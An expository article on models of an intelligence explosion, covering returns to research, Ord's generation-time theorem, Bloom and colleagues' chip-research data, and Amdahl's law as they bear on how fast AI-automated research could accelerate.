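Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to illustrate why the size of the feedback matters, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. The important number is k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in the reactor. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Chicago on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi had a control rod pulled out step by step until k reached 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

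The pile was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, k was 0.9946, too low for the reaction to sustain itself. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In a bomb, k may be about 2.3. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it adds.

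For AI, k stands for the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence. If k is below 1, each further gain requires exponentially more computing power and the process stops. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle". If k is slightly above 1, AIs gradually take over more of the world's research and the economy grows faster and faster, perhaps doubling in between a month and a year. He calls this "intelligence combustion" and attributes roughly this view to Hanson. He reserves "intelligence explosion" for when k is well above 1 and each round is short, so that an AI can rewrite its own software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

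This explains why Yudkowsky separates an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up. Hanson models an economy of brain emulations, which are software copies of human minds. Owners can copy these workers as fast as they can buy computers, so the economy doubles within months. But every worker still has human intelligence. The model leaves out minds smarter than any person, which might invent smarter ones still. Yudkowsky expects better minds to matter far more than additional ones, and points out that no number of chimpanzees could do a human's intellectual work.

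It also means Yudkowsky's own forecast does not rest on Moore's law, in either sense. He compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the AI reinvests every gain, the second multiplies about 6,300-fold in a year. An AI with a choice would put its effort into investments with the shorter cycle and leave new chips for later.

### Bostrom's crossover

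Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a more exact starting point, the crossover, when a system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than the rest of the world does. Bostrom defines the speed at which a system's intelligence rises as the effort that goes into improving it, divided by its resistance to improvement. At first the effort comes mainly from people. As *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, presents the argument, a human-level system reaches the crossover within minutes to years. The effort then grows with the system's own ability, while resistance does not grow much, so superintelligence follows within minutes to years as well.

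The step about resistance makes the same assumption Solomonoff made when he kept A constant. That assumption could be wrong, because improvements may become harder to find.

Machines match people when c is 2 in Solomonoff's equations and when V is 1 in Moravec's. By then progress is already twice as fast as it was with people alone, and it accelerates smoothly through that point. Bostrom's crossover is harder to reach, because he compares a single project with everyone else, including other AI projects. One reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* objects that projects often attract more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world, and that Bostrom gives no quantitative idea of where the crossover lies. This objection weakens the case for one project pulling ahead, but not the simpler idea that AI systems together might come to do more of the research than people do.

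### Faster minds and better minds

Chalmers distinguishes two processes that are often both called a "singularity". In a speed explosion, machines design faster processors, then run on them and design the next ones sooner. In an intelligence explosion, machines design more intelligent machines. Either could happen without the other. Solomonoff's and Moravec's models concern only speed and quantity, and their machines don't have to be cleverer than a good human engineer.

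The two processes would reinforce each other. In Chalmers's example, each machine needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four calendar years, and speed and intelligence would grow without limit. If the successors were 10% more intelligent but no faster, ten generations would take twenty years and make the machines only about 2.6 times as intelligent, assuming such a scale makes sense.

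Hutter doubts that speed alone makes much difference. If a mind and everything around it speed up equally, its behaviour stays the same and it notices nothing. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it also receives less new information per hour of thought. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can work out from limited information. Some tasks also have a maximum level of performance, so a computer that already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly cannot play it better by running faster. Greater intelligence also need not come from greater speed, since people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

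The difference may matter less for research than Hutter's examples suggest. An AI engineer with human-level ability that worked a thousand times as fast as a person would do almost three years' work in a day. If the work consisted entirely of thinking, chips would improve far faster than before, and so would any AI that benefits from better chips. This engineer would still not meet Good's original definition, because it could surpass the best human minds only in speed.

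### Experiments, factories and money

Chip research involves physical work as well as thinking. Engineers have to grow materials, print test patterns and wait for measurements, and then somebody has to build the equipment and run the factory. Hutter expects machines to do this work too, using the AIs' designs, but it would still take time. Suppose an 18-month generation consists of 12 months of thinking, which faster researchers can shorten, and 6 months of physical work, which they cannot. If the researchers' speed doubles with each generation, the generations take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months and approach 6, so progress levels off at three times its original speed.

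Better researchers would probably shorten the physical part as well, perhaps by replacing some experiments with simulations or designing factories that are quicker to build. But to produce a singularity they would have to keep shortening it without end, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. One of the slowest research loops he lists is developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. He expects this to take decades.

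The equations also assume that future inventions will arrive. Solomonoff pointed out that computing had become steadily cheaper only because engineers kept replacing the underlying technology. In 1985 he could see several promising successors, but he admitted that he had only a faith based on past performance that others would follow.

Money limits the pace too. In Solomonoff's model a constant budget is enough, because each dollar buys more every year, but Ord notes that Moore's law has required more and more capital and labour. AI researchers could replace the labour, but someone would still have to pay for each new factory. Even a design that is ready in a week earns nothing until the chips are made and sold.

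## The view that self-sustaining acceleration is what counts

Many economists and forecasters who wrote about AI in 2025 and 2026 focus on the speed of progress rather than on who does the research. For them, the important change comes when each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner, without anyone adding researchers or hardware. This may happen while human researchers are still working, and it may not have happened even after all of them have left.

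The disagreement shows in how people use the term "recursive self-improvement". *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists several uses. Some people, including Musk, mean any feedback from AI into AI development, which is close to Tyler's view. Others mean feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies the term only to an AI system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

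*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions going back to Good. The economist William Nordhaus would call it a singularity once economic growth passes 20% a year. Christiano asks whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Neither test depends on who does the work. Jack Clark of Anthropic has used both a "maximalist" definition, in which an AI designs its successor alone, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the gains compound.

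### Two definitions that leave room for people

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether acceleration is self-sustaining. It is if AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a mathematical singularity.)

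A laboratory that employed exactly 1,000 human researchers throughout could meet either definition. Cunningham and colleagues require that human labour does not grow, which is much weaker than requiring that it disappear. They treat AI's ability to replace researchers separately, and add that regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs even after AI could do the work as well and as cheaply.

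The definitions differ in the kind of acceleration they require. Suppose that AI doubles in quality in one year and that each later doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last. This acceleration is self-sustaining, but the pace takes about 15 years to double, and nobody would call that an explosion. Chan and colleagues therefore regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion, but not sufficient. It may not even be necessary. Ord points out that a single tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year, even if the pace never rose again. That would seem to meet Chan and colleagues' definition without any lasting acceleration.

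### The returns-to-research model

Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, for instance how little computing it needs to reach a given result. E is effective research effort. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

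Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(−β)E^λ. With a fixed research team, this rate falls as A rises, so progress slows. Humans have kept up the pace by adding more researchers.

Under full automation, better software also means more research. If a program needs half as much computing to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The model therefore sets E equal to kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes:

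dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now cA^(λ−β), where c is another constant. It rises with A if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. The growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when r is, but their values usually differ. With λ = 3 and β = 2, for example, r is 1.5 and p is 2. Ord and some other writers use r for the growth exponent, so values of r from different papers may not be comparable.

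Researchers can also try to measure the ratio r = λ/β before full automation. In this model, when human research effort grows at a steady rate, software quality eventually grows in proportion to effort raised to the power r, so each doubling of effort brings r doublings of quality.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates what happens if software takes a month to double just after full automation. The table is based on that calculation, in which λ is 1.

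| r | First five doublings, in days | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | slows down |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | stays the same |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | speeds up |

Even at r = 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as good in ten months. Forethought compares this with the total yearly improvement of leading AI systems at the time, including gains from more and better hardware. Progress that is slowing down can therefore look like an explosion for most of a year.

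### The condition while people still do part of the work

I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In this model, no explosion follows if r is below 1, even if machines have replaced every human researcher. Cunningham and colleagues use this point to argue that full automation isn't sufficient for an explosion.

Full automation isn't necessary either. Their condition has an extra factor, the elasticity s, which is the percentage by which research effort rises when software improves by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if r times s is above 1. Under full automation, s is 1 in the simple model, so the condition is just r > 1. While people do part of the work, s will usually be lower. Suppose that doubling the quality of software raises total research effort only 1.5-fold, because the human part doesn't grow. Then r has to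 be above 1.7. A field with an r of 1.9 would sustain its own acceleration while people still did part of the work, but one with an r of 1.2 would need more automation first.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI research is to this threshold. They take r to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With r at 1, reaching the threshold therefore requires a 4.5-point gain to double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

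The actual figure comes from comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive by 2026. Even if the whole gain came over those 16 points, productivity rose only 9% per point. Self-sustaining acceleration would have required a gain of about tenfold.

The result is reassuring, but its inputs are very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the threshold further away. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 understates the latest value. METR says it cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

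### Estimates of r for AI software

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and output by the average rate at which software became more efficient.

Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right, are very wide. The interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values at which progress would fizzle out.

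Ho and Whitfill also tried a more direct measure of effort, based on OpenAI's records between 2022 and 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, so total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of effort growth gives an r of about 0.96. Changing the measure of effort is therefore enough to move language models from clearly above the threshold to just below it.

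Forethought looked at more fields and found central estimates ranging from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Its best guess for AI software was 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues average the exponents that Ho and Whitfill found in the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate then rises in proportion to A^0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore makes progress 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software improvements cut the compute needed for training.

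| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3× |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3× |
| 6th | 1.2 | 15.2 | 5.1× |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11× |
| – | – | 19.0 | mathematical singularity |

In the model, progress after about 17 months is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The model reaches a mathematical singularity less than two months later, so some factor it leaves out would have to slow progress before then.

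The starting pace could be too slow, because full automation might begin with a large jump in research effort, which this calculation ignores. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day, and an AI needs about half a million to do a day of a researcher's work. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than today's AI. The starting pace could also be too fast, because software has been doubling every 4.5 months while the available hardware grew quickly, and the calculation holds hardware fixed.

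Tom Davidson of Forethought has a fuller model, which also includes limits on how far software can improve. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports his estimate from March 2025 that AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and possibly ten years of progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds hardware fixed and assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software. Under those assumptions, software would have to improve twice as fast as before to maintain the overall pace of AI progress.

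A value of 1.40 for λ is also hard to believe. It means that twice as many researchers working at the same time make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume a λ of at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, a forum post, uses an exponent of 0.7, so that twice the labour makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill themselves call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They say that they cannot reliably estimate λ and β separately from the data, and hope that the ratio is more reliable.

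But the ratio r alone doesn't determine how fast progress accelerates. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.505, r is still 1.39, but the growth rate rises only as A^0.195, and the pace takes 17 doublings and about 32 months to increase tenfold. So the time needed could be nearly twice the 17-month figure even if r is exactly right.

### Why r may be higher or lower

The estimates may be too high, mainly because hardware grew rapidly throughout the period they cover. More hardware lets researchers run more and larger experiments. Some software improvements also help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with little. If hardware growth caused part of the measured progress, r would be lower once hardware stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill find that, under one simple assumption about how experiments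 and researchers combine, fixed hardware cuts r to a third of its value, which puts all their central estimates below 1.

Another limitation is that economists tested the model on economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, while full automation could multiply effort many times over. The model sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that infinitely many would finish everything immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many excellent researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish and make some discoveries in sequence.

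Other gaps in the data suggest a higher r. Most estimates include only gains from the first and longest phase of training, leaving out improvements in later training and in the tools built around an AI. Forethought thinks these improvements could raise r by up to a factor of two. The model also treats a better AI as a larger number of AIs of the old quality, although a very large group of mediocre researchers may never replace one brilliant one.

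Counting papers can bias an estimate of r by missing relevant research. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. The true r is higher than the estimate if the omitted research grew more slowly than the counted research, and lower if it grew faster.

Ho and Whitfill want to replace these proxies with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. However, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, argues that today's experiments can't reveal whether full automation would be explosive, because the returns to AI's work will diminish as long as it cannot complete the research loop by itself. This is a serious problem for measuring r, but less of one for the broader test, since anyone can check whether progress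 is speeding up now.

### Which quantity has to speed up

That check requires a scale, and Ord shows that the result can depend on which one is used. For example, growth under Kurzweil's law is super-exponential, but it becomes steady doubling if researchers record the logarithm of each level. Ord sees no agreed way to choose between such scales for intelligence. But a mathematical singularity would appear on both scales, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

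Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural unit. Efficiency doubles when the same result takes half the training compute. But efficiency could accelerate while broader abilities do not. AI might become very good at tasks with quick, clear scores, such as making code run faster, and use this to improve its own algorithms. Its progress on messier work and its effect on the economy could still be slow.

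The acceleration could also be short. Suppose training consists of two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, training would still cost half as much as before, so efficiency would at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They use "self-sustaining" to describe progress at a given moment, so the term does not imply that the acceleration will continue.

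### Generation time and Ord's theorem

The standard model treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. In practice, AI improves in steps, because somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with research. Ord therefore follows the research loop one pass at a time, tracking how long each pass takes (its generation time) and how much improvement it brings.

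His theorem says that a mathematical singularity occurs if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times of infinitely many passes add up to a finite total.
- The improvements from those passes add up to more than any finite amount.

If one condition fails, the other cannot make up for it. Suppose that successive passes take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and that each multiplies A by 2^A. A soon becomes too large to write down, but there is no singularity, because the times add up without limit. Now suppose that the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. Infinitely many passes then fit into about 101 years, and A goes to infinity over that time.

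A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. A shrinking doubling time is not enough, because doublings can also become shorter when each generation brings a larger gain. In the example from Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. If a training run still took three months, each run would have to deliver about six doublings, a 64-fold improvement. Growth would be extremely fast, but with runs of fixed length it would never reach a singularity. Ord concludes that once the steps are taken into account, super-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal case, not the rare exception it is in continuous models.

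The theorem also limits what anyone can learn from a few years of data. Ord imagines an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Growth is speeding up, but if the pattern continued, the measure would stay finite at every date. Whether a process ends in a singularity depends on its entire future course, so an elasticity above 1 over some period is only limited evidence of one. The test of self-sustaining acceleration does not require a singularity, so this limit is less damaging to the view than it may seem.

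### Growth rates climb while people leave the loop

Because Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero, he expects an explosion to have four phases, which he numbers from 0 to 3:

- **Phase 0:** People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more of the work and passes become shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
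- **Phase 2:** Research is fully automated and passes can't become any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
- **Phase 3:** AI approaches some upper limit and growth levels off.

Suppose every pass makes AI 50% better. At first a pass takes twelve months, eleven of human work and one of machine time that cannot be shortened.

| Human work in each pass | Generation time | Growth per year |
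|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 12 months | 1.5× |
| 5 months | 6 months | 2.3× |
| 2 months | 3 months | 5.1× |
| none | 1 month | 130× |

All the acceleration here happens while AI is replacing human researchers. Once they have all been replaced, AI improves at a steady 130-fold a year until it nears its limit. Someone who looks for acceleration would therefore place the start of the explosion when people still do most of the research, much earlier than someone who dates it from full automation, when growth stops speeding up.

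In the standard model, if r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising after people have left the loop, because nothing in the equations prevents doublings from becoming shorter. Ord's second phase instead requires that, once machines run the whole loop, passes stop getting shorter and each one improves AI by the same percentage. He considers this quite plausible but has no measurements to support it. If each pass brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would keep accelerating even if every pass took the same time.

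## Whether past chip progress already includes the help of computers

Chip engineers have used computers for more than fifty years, so some of the past growth in computing power may already come from computers improving computers. Tyler believes the trend already includes this feedback. If the feedback accounts for a large share of past growth, machines that take over more of the research might only keep the trend going, but if the share is small, most of the effect is still to come.

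### Tyler and Yudkowsky on Intel's engineers

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) attributed to Tyler the argument that "chip engineers use computers now, so Moore's Law is already recursive". Tyler answered that he had not said this but would happily defend it. Both used "Moore's law" loosely to mean any exponential trend in computing.

Yudkowsky doubted that the engineers' computers made much difference. He compared them to a bond that pays $500 a year to someone who earns $100,000. The bond raises the owner's income once, but income grows exponentially only if the owner keeps reinvesting the payments. To find out which case chip research resembles, he imagined Intel's engineers working with ten-year-old computers, or with sealed computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that a doubling would take 19 months in the first case and 17 in the second, instead of 18. But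 he concluded that if the engineers were themselves programs running on the computers, chips from six doublings ahead would make their research 64 times as fast.

Tyler agreed that Intel's chips have only minor direct effects on productivity within Intel. He thought the larger effects came from outside the company, because the chips also help the people who write Intel's software tools and design its other equipment. In a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he called the chips "just one organ in the self-improving ecosystem that is human civilisation". An experiment that replaced only Intel's computers would not measure most of these outside effects.

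They resumed the argument in 2013. Yudkowsky wrote that "faster engineers should break upward" from the old trend, because "essentially constant human brain architectures" had produced all technology so far. Tyler objected that Yudkowsky was treating engineers as "a fixed quantity", although their culture, machines and software keep improving. He endorsed another reader's summary of his position, which was that each new computer already made engineers more productive, so the trend includes that help and there is no reason to expect progress to exceed it.

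Tyler is right that past chip progress already includes the help of computers, but it does not follow that full automation would leave the trend unbroken. Suppose a generation of chips takes 18 months of human thinking and 6 months of computer work, for a total of 24. Each new chip is more complex, but the computers improve just enough to keep their part at 6 months. The trend then fully includes their help and would collapse without it. Yet if the engineers began to think twice as fast, the next generation would take only 15 months. To rule out a break, Tyler would have to show that tools had already sped up research as a whole about as much as full automation would.

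Robin Hanson pointed out in the 2008 discussion that factors can promote one another's growth without making that growth accelerate. Tyler has good evidence that the factors promote one another's growth, but Yudkowsky is asking whether it accelerates.

### What computers do in chip design

Intel's engineers drew the layout of the company's first microprocessor by hand. It went on sale in 1971 and had about 2,300 transistors. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, released SPICE, a program that calculates the voltages and currents in a circuit before anyone builds it. During the 1980s, engineers increasingly used software to place components and route the wires between them. They also began to use a specialised programming language to describe what a chip should do, and let a program turn the description into circuits. By 2013 the largest of Intel's Core i7 processors had more than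 two billion transistors, and Yudkowsky himself noted that people could no longer design such a chip without computers.

Computers also check the design, since a mistake that reaches the factory is expensive. Engineers can't test every possible input. A circuit with 128 binary inputs has 2^128 combinations, which would take about ten billion billion years to test at a trillion per second. Engineers therefore simulate selected cases and use software to check the design's logic.

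Jed Harris, who had run an AI lab in Intel's process engineering area, gives the best testimony about how much this matters. He replied to Yudkowsky that more computing power does lead to faster progress, that the relationship is probably close to linear, and that "the multiplier is not small". For example, engineers use physical simulations to find the slowest signal paths on a chip, which limit its speed, and more accurate simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. One of his colleagues had also written software that let engineers watch a working chip through an electron microscope, and used it to find manufacturing faults nobody had been able to diagnose.

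Harris estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could go through a design cycle hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not known how heavily Intel depended on physics simulations.

But Harris distinguished between designing a chip and developing the process that manufactures it. The process determines how many transistors fit on a chip, and improving it takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which faster computers would not speed up. Harris had never worked as a process designer, so he cautiously assumed that extra computing power would not affect this part. If so, better computers might barely speed up Moore's law in the strict sense, much as Yudkowsky guessed. Harris expected the gains to come from more radical designs, such as chips that do much more of their work in parallel.

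### Whether simulation sets the pace

Some of Tyler's allies go further and argue that every generation of chips needs a long simulation on the previous generation, however clever the designers are. A chip with twice as many transistors takes roughly twice as much computing to simulate, but the computers running the simulation are also twice as fast, so the simulation takes about the same time in every generation. If it took up most of the cycle, this would explain why chips improved at a steady exponential rate and why smarter or faster designers could do little to speed up that progress.

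The benefit of faster designers depends on how much of the cycle the simulation takes. If the simulation takes one month of a twelve-month cycle, designers who worked instantly would make progress twelve times as fast. If it takes eleven months, progress would be only 9% faster.

There is good evidence against the stronger version. If the simulations had to run step by step on one processor, chip development should have slowed when single processors stopped getting faster at their old rate in 2004, yet transistor counts kept rising. If engineers could instead split the simulations among many processors, Intel could have bought more computers and moved ahead of the transistor trend. One reader of *Sustained Strong Recursion* thought it too much of a coincidence that parallel software would improve at exactly the rate needed to keep that trend going.

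Chip makers may have bought only as much simulation as they needed to stay on schedule, because doubling their computers would be cheaper two years later. That is plausible, but it would mean that the pace depends more on budgets and schedules than on simulation. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that Intel may have adjusted its overall research spending to deliver the doublings the industry expected. Progress could then look smooth despite large changes in how hard the work was, and those changes would show up in the spending.

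### Eighteen times the research effort

Bloom, Jones and two colleagues (2020) collected spending data and found, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Their 2017 working paper explains that they worked from spending instead of counting people. They added up the research and development budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of such people the budgets could have paid for, although some of the money went on equipment.

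For output, they assumed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years throughout, which is growth of about 35% a year (all rates here are continuously compounded). Research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. If each researcher had remained as productive as in 1971, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too. It stayed the same, so research productivity, the percentage gain per researcher, fell by 6.8% a year and halved about every ten years.

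The 18-fold figure depends on which spending counts. Using patents to narrow down every firm's research gives an 8-fold increase, and a broader measure gives 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but mostly because Intel grew from a small company that did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. A preliminary draft from January 2017 put the increase at more than 75-fold. All of these estimates show a large rise, which is enough to reject the idea that a constant number of engineers kept Moore's law going with ever better computers.

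Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this "harder". By its count, chip density has doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 32 million times as dense. It argues that going from 32 million to 64 million should unsurprisingly take 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two. Measured in transistors added, each researcher now achieves over a million times as much. The objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't change the calculation of r, which needs only the two growth rates.

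### An r of about 5 for hardware

Density doubled about 21.5 times in the 43 years, while research effort doubled 4.2 times, so the returns to research effort, r, were about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. Dividing the growth rates, 35% by 7%, gives the same result. Bloom and colleagues report the inverse, a β of 0.2.

This r for semiconductors is very high compared with that of the American economy as a whole, where β is 3.4 and r is therefore about 0.3. Research productivity in semiconductors fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so fast, and Bloom and colleagues find weaker diminishing returns there than in any other case they could compare. Yudkowsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman making the same point, that Intel does not employ 343 million people. If r had been 1 and tools had not helped, research effort would have had to grow as fast as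 transistor counts, about three-million-fold since 1971.

Other data give a similar figure. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Davidson's estimate of 5.2 (range 4.3 to 7.1), based on graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2022. The alternative spending measures in the 2017 working paper give 4.6 to 7.3, or 2.6 for Intel alone. The 75-fold increase in the earlier draft gives 3.5.

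The assumption of steady output may make r look too high. *Measuring Moore's Law* finds that improvements in microprocessor performance slowed dramatically after 2000. Bloom and colleagues say that any slowdown would strengthen their finding that research productivity fell. They are right, but a slowdown would also lower r. With average growth of 25% a year instead of 35%, r would be 3.6. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant measure is how much research a dollar of hardware can do, which may rise more slowly than the number of transistors.

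### What happens to r if better tools did much of the work

Tyler's point is the larger source of uncertainty. Bloom and colleagues count a computer that cost a year's salary in 1971 as the same research effort as one that cost a year's salary in 2014, although the second was vastly more powerful. They note that help from other fields would appear in their data as higher research productivity. Better tools would too, so engineers may have faced much steeper diminishing returns than appear in the data, with computers partly offsetting them.

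Suppose, for illustration, that better tools added 10 percentage points a year to the growth of effective research effort. Effort would then have grown by 17% a year instead of 7%, and r would fall from 5 to about 2. The table shows the results under other assumptions. The last column applies if computers do all the research from now on, spending stays fixed, the first doubling takes two years, and twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. It leaves out delays in building factories.

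| Contribution of better tools | Points a year | r | Next four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 24, 14, 8, 5 |
| Yudkowsky's guess of 17 months instead of 18 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 24, 14, 8, 5 |
| Illustrative case | 10 | 2.1 | 24, 17, 12, 8 |
| Enough to reduce r to 1 | 28 | 1 | 24, 24, 24, 24 |
| Effort rises in proportion to computing power | 35 | 0.8 | 24, 28, 32, 36 |

The lengths of the doublings are less certain than r. *GATE* assumes much more duplicated work, with an exponent of 0.4, so doubling the effort makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. At an r of 5.2, the doublings would then take 24, 19, 15 and 12 months, a much gentler acceleration.

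### Why past chip progress did not sustain itself

None of these assumptions makes past progress self-sustaining. Let s again be the elasticity of research effort, now with respect to chips instead of software. Chips improved by 35% a year, so tools added 35s points to effective effort, and budgets added another 7. That gives

r = 35/(7 + 35s)

So r times s is 35s/(7 + 35s). It would have to be above 1, but it is below 1 for every value of s because the budgets also contributed. If computers had supplied enough feedback on their own, the extra money and people would have made progress speed up. Instead, the industry needed 7% more research effort every year to keep the same pace.

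This counts against the strong form of Tyler's view, in which feedback from computers is enough to explain the trend. The feedback could still have been strong, because tools could have contributed far more than people did without contributing enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

Full automation would raise s to 1, so progress would accelerate if r were above 1. The historical figures imply that it is, unless tools added at least 28 points a year. Tyler's conclusion that progress need not accelerate would therefore hold only if tools had made researchers at least about 170,000 times as productive between 1971 and 2014. In the illustrative case, tools made them about 74 times as productive.

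The growth record alone is not enough to choose between these figures, because fast progress with slowly growing budgets could mean either that ideas were easy to find or that tools had become very good. A 170,000-fold gain is conceivable for laying out transistors, which software now does by the billion, but much harder to believe for developing a manufacturing process, where engineers still have to make test chips and measure them. So r for hardware is likely above 1, though perhaps well below 5. The estimate also leaves out the cost of building factories, which is not part of research spending.

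## How much progress can speed up while people still do part of the research

Most estimates of an accelerating research loop, for chips or for software, assume that research is already fully automated. Until it is, people and machines share the work, and the pace depends on how long the machines have to wait for the people. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, gives the simplest estimate of how much research can speed up during this period.

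### Amdahl's law

Suppose that machines do a share f of the work S times as fast as people did, and that the rest takes as long as before and has to follow in sequence. The whole job then becomes

1/(1 − f + f/S)

times as fast. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies this to science. If 40% of the work becomes 90 times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.65 times as fast. Even if the machines' part becomes instant, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − f).

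| Share the machines do | Speed-up if machines are 10 times as fast | Speed-up if machines are instant |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3× | 1.35× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 100× |

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude completed 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026 with only high-level supervision.

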